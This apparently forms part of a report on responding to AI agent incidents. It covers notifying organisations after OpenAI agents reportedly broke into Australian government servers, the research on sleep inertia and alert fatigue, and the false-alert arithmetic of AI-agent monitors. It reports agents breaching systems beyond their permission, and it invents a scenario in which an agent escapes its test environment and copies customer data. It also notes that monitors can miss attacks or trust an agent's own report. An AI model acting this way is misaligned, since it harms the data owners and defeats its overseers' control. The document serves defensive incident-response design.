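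It would be hard for an AI company to keep such a directory by itself. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, Information Age reported, and it could not have known in advance which ones. A national desk, at ASD for example, could give companies a single number to call and keep a list of contacts at each agency. Its staff might also spot a pattern across incidents that individual agencies would miss. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some federal and some state, and each agency could see only its own part. However, the desk could become a bottleneck, and it cannot switch off another agency's server, so the company should still contact the affected agency directly.

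The listed number has to reach someone who is awake. Services Australia's operations centre was already staffed overnight, and a call there at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday could have started the work that did not begin until Monday.

The recipient of an alert also needs to be able to reach the sender quickly. On 17 September ASD helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. KBIA reported that until that briefing, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done. A notice should therefore include a phone number for someone at the sending company who knows the case and is available immediately.

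The person on duty can check such a call or email by ignoring any phone number in the message, calling the company at the number listed in the directory, and asking whether it sent the notice. This takes a few minutes, and a hoaxer could pass the check only by tampering with the directory or taking over the company's phone line. A digital signature on the email would serve the same purpose if the receiver already had the company's key. According to Information Age's timeline, nobody in the Australian government contacted OpenAI until Wednesday 16 September, after the agency had spent two days confirming by technical means that the flaw was real.

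Calling back proves who sent the notice, but the company may still be mistaken about what happened, so the receiver has to decide how much to do before confirming the details. Taking a statistics portal offline for a night inconveniences only a few researchers, so a notice from a confirmed sender is enough reason to do it. Shutting down Medicare payments would need better evidence. If agencies closed services because of unconfirmed emails, anyone could shut down a service by sending one.

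The sender should work through an ordered list of contacts, waiting, say, 30 minutes for each, until a named person acknowledges the notice. An automatic receipt doesn't count, since it shows only that a mailbox exists. If Optus had been waiting for an acknowledgement, it would have discovered by mid-afternoon on Thursday that nobody was reading its emails. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have started looking for another contact before dawn in Australia. ASD and the minister's office could also follow the rule for their own messages, since the staffer Optus copied in may have assumed that the department already knew.

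### Early notice or accurate notice

AI companies have good reasons to check before they send a notice. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and some of what it found in Australia was minor. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents failed to get past access controls, and the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public, according to IT-Online. If companies reported every suspicious record immediately, agencies would receive many messages that needed no action.

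An early figure can also mislead, as Optus's 10 calls did. The government might have relaxed if it had read the emails on time.

Fear of publicity is a weaker reason to delay a warning, because a company can tell a system's owner in confidence long before it tells the public. Gallagher's staff did worry that OpenAI would reveal the breach before the government was ready, and OpenAI's published framework has a "Slow Track" for disclosing incidents that affect other organisations.

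Early notice helps because the owner of an affected system can do things the AI company can't. Services Australia could have started closing the portal, searching its own logs and replacing credentials in August, while OpenAI went on investigating. A company may also gain little by waiting, since OpenAI was still wrong about the credentials after four weeks.

Much of the conflict disappears if the first notice is short and separates what has happened from how serious it is. If OpenAI's internal record of 12 August contained the basic facts, the company could have sent something like this the same day, and none of it would have needed correcting in September: "One of our AI models broke into the server behind your Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. The flaw it used may still be open. We don't yet know whether it took credentials, so please assume that it did. Our duty engineer is on the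 number below, and we will write again by 5 p.m. tomorrow."

Optus's first email came close to this, since its author admitted having no further details yet. The second gave a reassuring number and promised another update only if more information came in. "At least 10 calls, and we are still counting" would have been just as quick to write and would have prompted officials to keep asking.

OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks* reported that, around the end of September, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster than four weeks, and probably fast enough when the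 agent has stopped, but too slow for an attack that spreads as quickly as the one on Hugging Face.

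## What people can do just after being woken

Services Australia's operations centre had staff awake at 2:42 a.m., but a responder on call at home will be asleep at that hour. The page has to wake the responder, who then has to understand it while still thinking slowly. Sleep researchers have studied both problems for decades, usually with fires, flights and hospital patients in mind.

### Sounds that wake people

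The traditional smoke alarm beeps at a high pitch, above 3,000 hertz (Hz, or vibrations per second). Dorothy Bruck, Ian Thomas and their colleagues at Victoria University in Melbourne compared it with a much lower sound, the 520 Hz square wave. This is a buzzing note about an octave above middle C, with fainter tones at odd multiples of that frequency. These tones stimulate different parts of the inner ear, which probably makes the sound seem louder than a sound meter would measure.

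Bruck, Ball and colleagues (*How does the pitch and pattern of a signal affect auditory arousal*, 2009) collected results from experiments that played a 75-decibel alarm, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, for 30 seconds to people in deep sleep. The table shows the share who slept through it.

| Sleepers | Number tested | High-pitched tone | 520 Hz square wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 26 | 24 | 31% | 0% |
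| Young adults with 0.05% blood alcohol | 32 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Adults aged 65 to 83 | 42 | 18% | 4.5% |
| Hard-of-hearing adults | 38 | 56% | 8% |

Half of a group of 14 young adults who had drunk more, to a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, slept through the low sound. The high-pitched tone woke all 34 adults in another experiment on the same list, but they had two minutes to wake and some were not in deep sleep.

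Bruck and colleagues then tried nine sounds on 39 people aged 18 to 27, starting quietly during the deepest sleep and raising the volume every 30 seconds. The 520 Hz square wave woke them at 45.5 decibels on average, and a 400 Hz version did about as well. White noise had to reach 59.6 decibels, and one siren-like whoop 66.3. But the 520 Hz sound woke some people at 35 decibels, the quietest setting, and others only at 65.

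These volunteers knew that a sound was coming and that they had to respond, which probably helped. Bruck and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which the share of people waking from the deepest sleep rose from 8% to 100% when they had a motive to respond to a particular signal. Sleepers also get used to noises they hear often. A page should therefore have its own sound, and the responder should learn it before the first night on call.

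Phones have problems that smoke alarms don't. Many people silence their phones at night, so the responder has to set the paging app and its phone number to override both the mute switch and the do-not-disturb setting. These are often separate permissions, and a software update or a change of number can undo them. A test call at bedtime, with the phone locked and in its usual night settings, checks them all. The responder should also check from the pillow that the ringtone is loud enough, because a 520 Hz tone may be faint on a small phone speaker, which reproduces low notes weakly.

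Vibration is a poor substitute for sound. Even pillow and bed shakers woke fewer people in tests than the 520 Hz signal did, and a phone buzzing on a bedside table shakes the sleeper far less. A second device, such as a spare phone or a speaker plugged into the wall, can still sound the alert if the main phone's battery is flat or a forgotten setting silences it. If the second device is across the room, the responder has to get out of bed to silence it, which makes them less likely to fall asleep again after acknowledging the page.

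### The first half-hour awake

Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck tested how well people make decisions after a fire alarm wakes them. Twelve young adults practised a computer game in which they sent a truck and a helicopter to fight forest fires, then slept in a laboratory. The alarm woke each person twice, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Each time, they stayed in bed under a dim light and played ten three-minute rounds. Their score was the share of trees and houses they saved, minus the share that would have survived if they had done nothing.

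In the first round after being woken, participants' scores were 51% of their fully awake scores for the same round if they had been in deep sleep, and 65% if they had been in REM sleep.

Two accounts of the same study differ on how long the impairment lasted. In the Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997), a draft of the study, people woken from deep sleep did clearly worse for 12 minutes and were back to 96% in the next round of testing. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) describes the version published in 1999 and reports that performance stayed below its best until testing stopped at 30 minutes, although most of the loss had gone after 20. The draft's tests for statistical significance covered only the first 15 minutes, so a smaller impairment may have lasted longer.

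Fischer and colleagues reviewed 70 experiments on sleep inertia, the impairment people experience just after waking, for the European Union's aviation safety agency, which wanted to know how soon a resting pilot could take over. In 36 of the 45 studies that measured duration, the impairment was gone within 35 minutes. But 68 of the 70 studies took place in laboratories, and only two tested decision-making.

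The other decision-making study, by Horne and Moseley (2011), more closely resembles an AI incident. Part-time junior officers had 15 minutes to plan a response, on paper, to a surprise attack, and the situation changed halfway through. Ten of them started at 3:06 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. Eight failed, and four could not cope with the change. In a comparison group that had slept for seven and a half hours and been up for an hour, three of ten failed and everyone coped with the change. The night group recognised threats and organised a plan as well as the comparison group, skills that had been drilled into them in training. They were worse at using the resources they had and at separating relevant information from irrelevant. Short sleep, the time of night and recent waking all put the night group at a disadvantage, and the experiment cannot show which mattered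 most.

Sleep inertia also follows a good night's sleep. Wertz and colleagues (2006) gave a simple arithmetic test to people who had just slept for up to eight hours, then kept them awake for 26 hours and tested them again. Fischer and colleagues report that the participants did worse immediately after waking than at the end of the 26 hours. Only nine people took part, according to ABC News' *Study* (2006). Scheer and colleagues (2008) woke people at different points in the body's daily cycle and found that they were most impaired at adding numbers during the biological night, the hours when the body is set for sleep. The impairment passed within 20 minutes at every point in the cycle.

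Doctors on call provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. The limbic's *On call doctors need 12 minutes to regain cognitive function after naps* reported a study of 43 anaesthetists over 75 night shifts at a Swedish hospital. Their test scores returned to normal about 12 minutes after they woke from a nap. However, 5% were too impaired to finish the tests, so the worst-affected doctors may need longer. Fischer and colleagues' review includes another hospital study, in which junior doctors reacted slowly for an hour after waking on call. They had slept for just over two hours on average, and the researchers tested each of them only once.

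A newly woken person can still do something simple and familiar. Wörle and colleagues let tired people doze in a simulator of a self-driving car, then woke them and asked them to take the wheel. All of them did so within 15 seconds, but for the next three to five minutes they drifted within their lane by as much as 25 centimetres. Drivers whose blood alcohol was above the legal limit in many countries had drifted by 5 centimetres in the same simulator. Simple tasks are not always safe, however. In four experiments that compared simple with complex tasks, performance suffered more on the simple tasks in two and on the complex tasks in the other two. The driving results support asking a responder to take one practised action, but not leaving that person to manage the incident alone.

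Newly woken people also tend to lose more speed than accuracy. Speed fell more than accuracy in 12 of the 21 studies that compared the two, and accuracy fell more in only one. A sleepy engineer may therefore need extra time to work accurately, and hurrying them could cause mistakes.

### What clears the head fast enough

Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2022) wrote in *I Want to Be Safe and Not Still Half Asleep* that nothing people do on waking had clearly reduced sleep inertia within ten minutes in controlled tests. An older experiment in the Fischer review seems to conflict with this. Tassi and colleagues played loud, steady noise to people who had just woken from a nap, and it removed an impairment that otherwise lasted 9 to 15 minutes. Few people have tested noise since, and an engineer would struggle to talk to a colleague over it.

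Bright light is easier to use. In a 2022 experiment by Hilditch and colleagues, people woken from deep sleep had fewer lapses of attention under blue-enriched light than under dim red light, apparently from the start, although they did not react faster overall. Switching on an ordinary bedroom lamp takes a second, though its light is not the same as the light tested. The page could switch the lamp on automatically, so the responder would not have to remember.

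Caffeine reduces grogginess after waking, but it takes time to work. Military personnel who chewed caffeine gum as soon as they woke at 1 a.m. reacted faster than a placebo group after 12 minutes. When they woke at 6 a.m., the advantage was clear only after 18 minutes. Drinking coffee before a short nap can prevent the grogginess altogether, but people on call can't plan this because they don't know when an alert will wake them.

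Exercise has given mixed results. After a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike, people felt less sleepy but did no better on mental tests. A gentler, longer routine worked better in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* (Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues, 2026). Forty-two volunteers stayed up all night and the next day, slept for three hours and woke at 7 a.m. A third of them then did five minutes of deep breathing, shoulder and arm movements and squats, which they had practised for a week. They reacted about 49 milliseconds faster than a control group in the first 20 minutes and had fewer lapses.

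That is the most promising result for someone who has to respond quickly, but it comes from groups of only 14 people, who knew which treatment they were getting. Nobody has shown that reacting faster to a signal on a screen means making better decisions about an AI agent. The routine takes five minutes, and the responder has time for it only once the agent has stopped.

A melodic alarm tone might help a little. In a study at home, people who woke to one had fewer lapses in attention than those who woke to a plainer sound, though they didn't react any faster. This small, uncertain benefit doesn't justify replacing a sound proven to wake people with one that might not.

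### Why feeling awake is a poor guide

People are bad at judging when they have recovered. In 23 of the 30 studies that Fischer and colleagues compared, how sleepy people felt did not match how well they performed. Nine of these mismatches are worrying because performance was impaired but people felt no sleepier than usual. In one experiment, volunteers rated their performance as improved after a nap when it had not changed. Pisani and Bruck's volunteers felt groggy for longer after REM sleep, although they had made worse decisions after deep sleep.

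A company should therefore set a fixed wait after waking instead of asking responders whether they feel ready. The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) advises waiting at least 20 minutes before making an important decision or doing a safety-critical task, including driving. Fischer and colleagues recommend that regulators assume 35 minutes. The longer figure makes sense for irreversible steps, if someone has already made the situation safe.

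Kovac and colleagues note that people on call sleep less even on nights when nobody rings, and lost sleep can prolong the impairment that follows waking. McHill and colleagues found that volunteers limited to an average of 5.6 hours of sleep a day were impaired for more than 70 minutes after waking, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for those allowed eight hours. An engineer near the end of a bad week on call may therefore need far longer than the usual half-hour to recover.

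Some nurses, emergency workers and helicopter pilots try to avoid grogginess by staying awake. The Sleep Research Society warns that this can backfire because they lose sleep they need. Kovac and colleagues asked 92 Australian emergency workers what would help. Many said they had no time for remedies on waking, and some suggested fewer on-call periods and better screening of calls. The workers chose to answer the survey, so it can't show how common these views are. Both suggestions would also help people who respond to AI incidents lose less sleep.

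### Pause first, think afterwards

In the invented Sunday incident, the engineer woke at 3:10 a.m. and took 20 minutes to understand the page. If sleep inertia doubled that to 40 minutes, the agent would stop at 4:08, five minutes after it had finished copying the data. The engineer could avoid this by pausing the agent before investigating. If that takes five minutes, the agent stops at 3:15 and the engineer has time to wake up properly.

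The responder's first action should be reversible, such as suspending the agent while keeping its work and records. A rule to pause when in doubt, like OpenAI's, suits someone who has just woken because they can follow it without being sure what is wrong.

The responder should not have to remember anything to do it. Passwords, server names and typed commands are all easy to get wrong at 3 a.m. A fingerprint can replace the password, and a button in the page can identify the right agent. After that, a short checklist on the same screen could read:

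1. Pause the agent.
2. Turn on the light and stand up.
3. Check that the screen shows the agent as stopped.
4. Call the colleague on duty.
5. Delete nothing and restart nothing until you have both agreed.

No experiment in the sleep research tested such a list. We based it on the officers in Horne and Moseley's study, who kept their drilled skills but struggled to adapt. The list therefore puts routine steps first and leaves the difficult judgements to a conversation. Responders would need to practise it while awake.

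Step 5 covers actions such as wiping a server, deleting an account or letting the agent back onto the network. A second person should read the evidence independently and say aloud what the action will do before either of them approves it. Two people who have just woken could easily miss the same thing, so the second person should already be awake.

### Colleagues in another time zone

A company with staff in San Francisco and London could cover the whole day without waking anyone, because 3 a.m. in San Francisco is 11 a.m. in London. For most of the year, a London shift from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. runs from midnight to noon in San Francisco, and a San Francisco shift from noon to midnight covers the rest. Weekends need the same rota, because a colleague who is awake on a Sunday may still be away from their laptop.

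The London engineer must also have the authority and access to stop a California team's run. Otherwise the engineer will have to wake somebody for permission, which still delays the response. Each handover should cover which agents are running, what they are meant to do and anything odd that people have already noticed. OpenAI's incident leaders did not receive this kind of information in July.

A small company without a second office could pay for a night shift, or share one with other firms, though outsiders would then need access to sensitive systems. People on night shifts get tired, but the results from Wertz and colleagues suggest that somebody who has been up all night may still outperform somebody who woke a minute ago. Short naps can help night workers. Respiratory Therapy reported a trial in October 2026 in which trainee anaesthetists on 24-hour shifts had scheduled half-hour breaks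 and slept for 22 minutes on average. They scored 11% higher on skills such as leadership in a simulated cardiac arrest. Naps of 20 minutes or less also leave little grogginess, according to Fischer and colleagues, but another person would have to watch the alerts meanwhile.

### Rewriting a page

The wording of a page affects how much a sleepy reader has to work out. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen, who reviewed research on public disaster warnings in 1990, concluded that a good warning says who is sending it, what the danger is, where it is, how much time there is, and what to do. Later research on phone alerts in the United States found that very short messages can leave people searching for more information before they act. Shortening a page therefore helps only if it keeps all five pieces of information.

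Here is an invented page of the kind that monitoring software might produce for the Sunday incident:

> SEV1 (auto) / mon-prod-7 / policy_score 0.94, threshold 0.90 / category: unauthorised_access / reason: none given / run 8f3e-22c1, build 0917-rc2 / 41 similar events grouped. Possible anomalous egress from eval-net-4 at 09:48 UTC. May relate to known issue 5512. Please review the trace, assess impact and consider suspending credentials, terminating the run and/or informing stakeholders as appropriate. See also: trace, dashboard, runbook, policy, contacts.

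A better version would be:

> PAUSE THE AGENT "HERON" NOW.
>
> It has left its test environment and appears to be copying customers' private data to an outside server. It could finish by 4:03 a.m.
>
> Press the button below. Heron will stop, its work will be saved, and we can restart it later. Then call Maya in London, who is on duty.
>
> Security monitoring, 3:03 a.m. Sunday

The revised page puts the instruction first and lists one action instead of several. With the old page, the engineer had to assess the impact before choosing an action, and that kind of judgement suffers most in the first minutes after waking.

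The revised alert leaves out the score, the build number and the count of similar events. They may help Maya diagnose the problem, but they don't change her first step, and she can read them on a full screen. The alert identifies the run by a name instead of a code because people can easily confuse two strings of letters and numbers. It also replaces "Anomalous egress from eval-net-4" with a plain description of what the agent is doing and to whose data.

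The old page showed the time in UTC, so an engineer in San Francisco would have had to subtract seven hours. In the experiments by Wertz and Scheer, people did arithmetic badly just after waking. The new page shows local time and a deadline. If the monitor cannot estimate the deadline, the page should list the time left as unknown, because a guess could falsely reassure the reader.

"Known issue 5512" is the hardest cut to defend, since that issue might be the real cause. But a tired person reading it at 3 a.m. could take it as a reason to go back to bed, and if the issue does turn out to be the cause, the company has lost only a few hours of work by pausing. The words "appears to be" convey the uncertainty without suggesting that the engineer should resolve it before pausing.

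Telling the engineer that Heron's work will be saved makes it easier to press the button, but the company has to make sure that this is true. The button should open only inside the company's own app, after a fingerprint check, so that a forged message cannot lead the engineer to a fake login page. Finally, the revised alert names Maya instead of "stakeholders", so the engineer doesn't have to work out whom to call.

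Nobody has published a trial of either kind of page on sleeping people who are on call for AI incidents. A company could run a small one during its night drills by randomly sending each version to half of the participants. The company would time them from the first ring to the correct action and count how many paused the wrong agent. Each drill disrupts somebody's sleep, so the company should give that person the next morning off.

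## How too many alarms stop people responding

An engineer may not respond even to a clear page if they have had thirty others that month and none of them mattered. This is called alert fatigue. Hospitals and refineries, where people call alerts alarms, have studied it for decades.

### Hospital monitors

The monitor beside an intensive care bed raises an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. Monitors for the 461 patients raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, which is about one every eight minutes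 at each bed.

Four nurse scientists then used the stored recordings to check 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false and 1,405 true. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, as were almost 97% of those for one type of slow rhythm.

Even true alarms often needed no treatment. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. One patient, whose implanted device ended each episode, accounted for 334 of them. Only 12 of the other 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died, so nurses could not safely ignore this kind of alarm.

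A few patients set off many of the alarms. One had a weak electrical signal at most of the electrodes and set off 45% of all the alarms that the nurses checked. Another electrode had a stronger signal, but the software did not use it properly. Another patient's heart beat 130 to 135 times a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The 88.8% figure therefore depends heavily on one hospital's settings and one unusual patient.

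In a 2017 study, Christopher Bonafide and his colleagues used video cameras at a children's hospital to measure how nurses responded to alarms, which Drew and colleagues had not done. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms they recorded needed action. Nurses typically took about ten minutes to respond, and they became slower with each hour of their shift. In an earlier study by the same group, nurses responded more slowly when a patient had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Alert fatigue could explain this, but nurses may also have been busier at those times.

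Researchers still cannot say how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that evidence for the exact relationship is lacking and that experts have not agreed how to measure alarm fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. The survey was small, and nurses who find the alarms exhausting may choose to work less.

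### The Boston ward

Boston Medical Center reduced the noise on a cardiac ward mainly by changing its monitors' settings. Audible alarms fell from an average of 87,823 a week (almost nine a minute) to 9,967 (about one a minute), according to *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The hospital widened the heart-rate limits that triggered an alarm, and nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients. The total number of alarms fell even though the hospital also made alarms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, audible for the first time.

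The hospital also made some alarms more urgent. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reported that the hospital raised alarms for slow and fast heart rates from "warning" to "crisis". Linson (2014), in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*, explains that a crisis alarm requires immediate action, whereas previously only warnings had come before life-threatening events. The change probably reduced the noise too, because a nurse who must respond to an alarm every time has a good reason to correct a setting that keeps triggering it. The hospital made all these changes together, so its figures don't show which helped most.

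Becker's Hospital Review reports no adverse events attributed to the changes, and Linson says patient safety improved. James Piepenbrink, the hospital's director of clinical engineering, said staff responded more because the remaining alarms were all actionable, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. But he was judging his own hospital's project, and the trial covered one ward for six weeks. If the new settings harmed one patient a year, a six-week trial would have about a nine in ten chance of showing no harm. The results justified extending the changes to other wards, as the hospital did, while still watching for missed emergencies.

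### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. The operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the "barrage of alarms" they faced. Eventually liquid overfilled a vessel in the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

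HSE's investigators found that 275 alarms reached the two operators in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. About 87% of the refinery's configured alarms were high priority, so the label did little to help the operators decide where to look. The screens also gave them no good overview of the plant. Fewer alarms might have left them time to find the stuck valve, but they would still have had to realise that the display was wrong.

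### Overload, distrust and habituation

Overload happens when alarms arrive faster than people can deal with them, even if every alarm is true. Control-room guidance assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover, according to *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre. At that pace, the final 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have given two operators almost 23 hours of work each. Adding staff and combining alarms that have the same cause can both help.

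Learned distrust is a judgement that the next alarm is probably false because most of the previous ones were. James Bliss and his colleagues demonstrated it in a 1995 experiment, in which students doing another task heard alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. If only a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds this way will miss about three-quarters of the real emergencies, unless they have another way to tell which alarms are true. Restoring responders' trust requires making the alarms more accurate, which adding staff doesn't do.

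Habituation is the weakening of an automatic reaction to a repeated sound or sight. It doesn't depend on judgement, so a nurse can believe alarms are important and still stop noticing them. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. Habituation would explain why nobody remembered the alarms, though people can also forget a sound they did hear. Habituation is another reason to give pages their own sound and keep it for serious alerts.

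A busy ward can have all these problems at once, which makes it hard to know which one delayed a particular response. A company can still look for clues in its records. If responders are slow only when several pages arrive together, the likely problem is overload. If they acknowledge pages promptly but close them without opening the evidence, they may have stopped believing the alerts.

### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf effect

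Tornado warnings are a useful test of whether a few false alarms make people lose trust, because most people receive too few warnings to suffer from overload or habituation. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where false alarms had been more common, even after allowing for other differences such as the strength of the storm. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a moderately large difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Joseph Trainor and his colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came.

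JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), however, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. People also overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. Residents who don't know that record are unlikely to learn distrust from it. But people may say they would shelter and then not do it, which is one reason to give the casualty figures more weight.

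Professionals sometimes keep responding despite many false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined 495 automatic warnings to air traffic controllers that aircraft might come too close together. Almost half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers had often begun to act before the warning sounded, and they could check it in seconds because they could see the aircraft on radar. An engineer may need twenty minutes to check an alert about an AI agent.

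On-call engineers are more like the students in Bliss's experiment than like residents of a tornado county, because they get many alerts and usually find out whether each one was real. Learned distrust is therefore a serious risk for them, although nobody has measured it for AI incidents.

Telling people how reliable a warning is may help. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. A page to a responder could similarly read, "About half of these alerts turn out to be real. Pause the agent anyway."

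### Rules from the control room

ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) explains that until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a control panel, so engineers had to justify adding it. On a computer, an engineer can add one with a click. ABB, which sells control systems, argues that this is why modern plants have so many alarms.

Two documents now guide most efforts to remove unnecessary alarms. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is guidance from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is an American standard. In both, an "alarm" is similar to a page to an on-call responder because it should interrupt someone only when that person needs to respond.

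HSE wants each alarm to be useful, relevant and matched to a defined response, with enough time to carry it out. A routine event such as "pump stopped" should go into a log instead. Anyone who proposes a new page about AI agents should have to write down what the responder will do when it arrives. If the responder could wait until Monday to look, the alert should be a ticket.

**Few priority levels.** The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) recommends no more than four. Engineers should assign them by how much harm the operator can prevent and how soon they must act. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At Milford Haven, the high-priority group was about 17 times as large as this guideline would allow. (The guideline concerns alarms that sound, while the 87% covers alarms set up on the system, so the comparison is rough.)

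An operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes in normal conditions, and no more than ten in any ten minutes during an upset. A higher rate is an alarm flood, which should occur less than 1% of the time. Plants measure both the average and the peak rate. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate warns that operators are very likely to abandon an alarm system that produces more than ten alarms a minute, and the system at Milford Haven produced 25 a minute.

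These rates suit somebody awake at a control desk. An engineer paged every ten minutes all night would barely sleep, so people on call need a much lower limit.

One failure can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends showing the alarm that triggered a shutdown and hiding those that follow from it. The directorate prefers to keep the hidden alarms available to operators in a more detailed display rather than delete them, because they may help explain what happened.

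When a responder pauses an AI agent, the agent's unfinished jobs and lost connections may set off more alerts. Software can hide those, but it should immediately send an alert if the agent is still running despite the pause. Similarly, after an emergency shutdown, control rooms hide the alarms for pumps that have stopped as expected but still alert the operator if a valve has failed to close.

Suppressing alarms can also hide important problems. The hospital monitors that Drew and colleagues studied show a silent message when movement disturbs the heart signal. If the disturbance continues, the monitor stops checking for dangerous rhythms and sounds an alarm. A hospital that silenced this alarm as a mere technical fault would leave the patient unprotected. Likewise, a company should never suppress an alert that a monitor watching its AI agents has stopped working. Nor should it suppress alerts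 because of a signal that may be wrong, such as an agent's own report that it has finished.

Grouping alerts by cause can also leave an attack hard to notice. If software had put all the early probes of Hugging Face into one low-priority ticket, the responders' screens would have been less cluttered, but the attack would have been no easier to see. A group's priority should therefore rise as the group grows and when a new kind of activity appears in it.

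These rules are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than their wide use suggests, and their exact numbers are rules of thumb. The IChemE Safety Centre says that operators stop believing a poorly performing alarm system, but gives no data. ABB describes an Egyptian gas plant that went from 400 alarms per ten minutes to 8, while shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. However, ABB did the work and chose the example, and its presentation doesn't rule out other reasons for the improvement.

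### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true:

*PPV = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)*

It depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how common the danger is. If *p* is the share of agent sessions that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous sessions that the monitor detects, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, then:

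*PPV = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor detects 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it produces 0.99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (999,999 × 0.001). The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are true, is 0.99 ÷ 1,000.99, or about 0.1%.

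Although the monitor is right about 99.9% of sessions, 99.9% of its flags are false alarms. No company could page a person for every flag. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than ten people reading for eight hours a day. The flags would include about one dangerous session a day, which a tired reviewer might well dismiss by the end of a shift.

If a second check, such as a slower AI model that reads the whole session, removes 99.9% of the false alerts and keeps all the true ones, about one false alert and one true alert remain each day. The PPV then rises to about 50%.

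This result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both models wrongly flag the same kind of harmless work, the second will remove far fewer false alerts. The result also depends on how often real danger occurs. If only one session in 100 million is dangerous, the same two checks will produce about 100 false pages for every true one. A responder could then go three months without seeing a real incident, and learn to expect every page to be false.

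### What a second check can cost

A filter can discard the true alert. The table shows how the results change if the second check is imperfect. It assumes one dangerous session a day, or 365 a year.

| Checks | False alerts per day | Dangerous sessions missed per year | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 1,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Second check removes 99.9% of false alerts and keeps every true one | 1 | 4 | 50% |
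| Second check removes 99.9% of false alerts but also discards 10% of true ones | 1 | 40 | 47% |
| Second check removes only 99% of false alerts and keeps every true one | 10 | 4 | 9% |

In the third row, the company misses ten times as many dangerous sessions, but its responders would hardly notice because they still get about two pages a day, and almost half are real. A company that judged its filter by PPV or staff satisfaction would think it was working well. Similarly, the fact that the Boston ward became quieter does not show that nobody missed an emergency.

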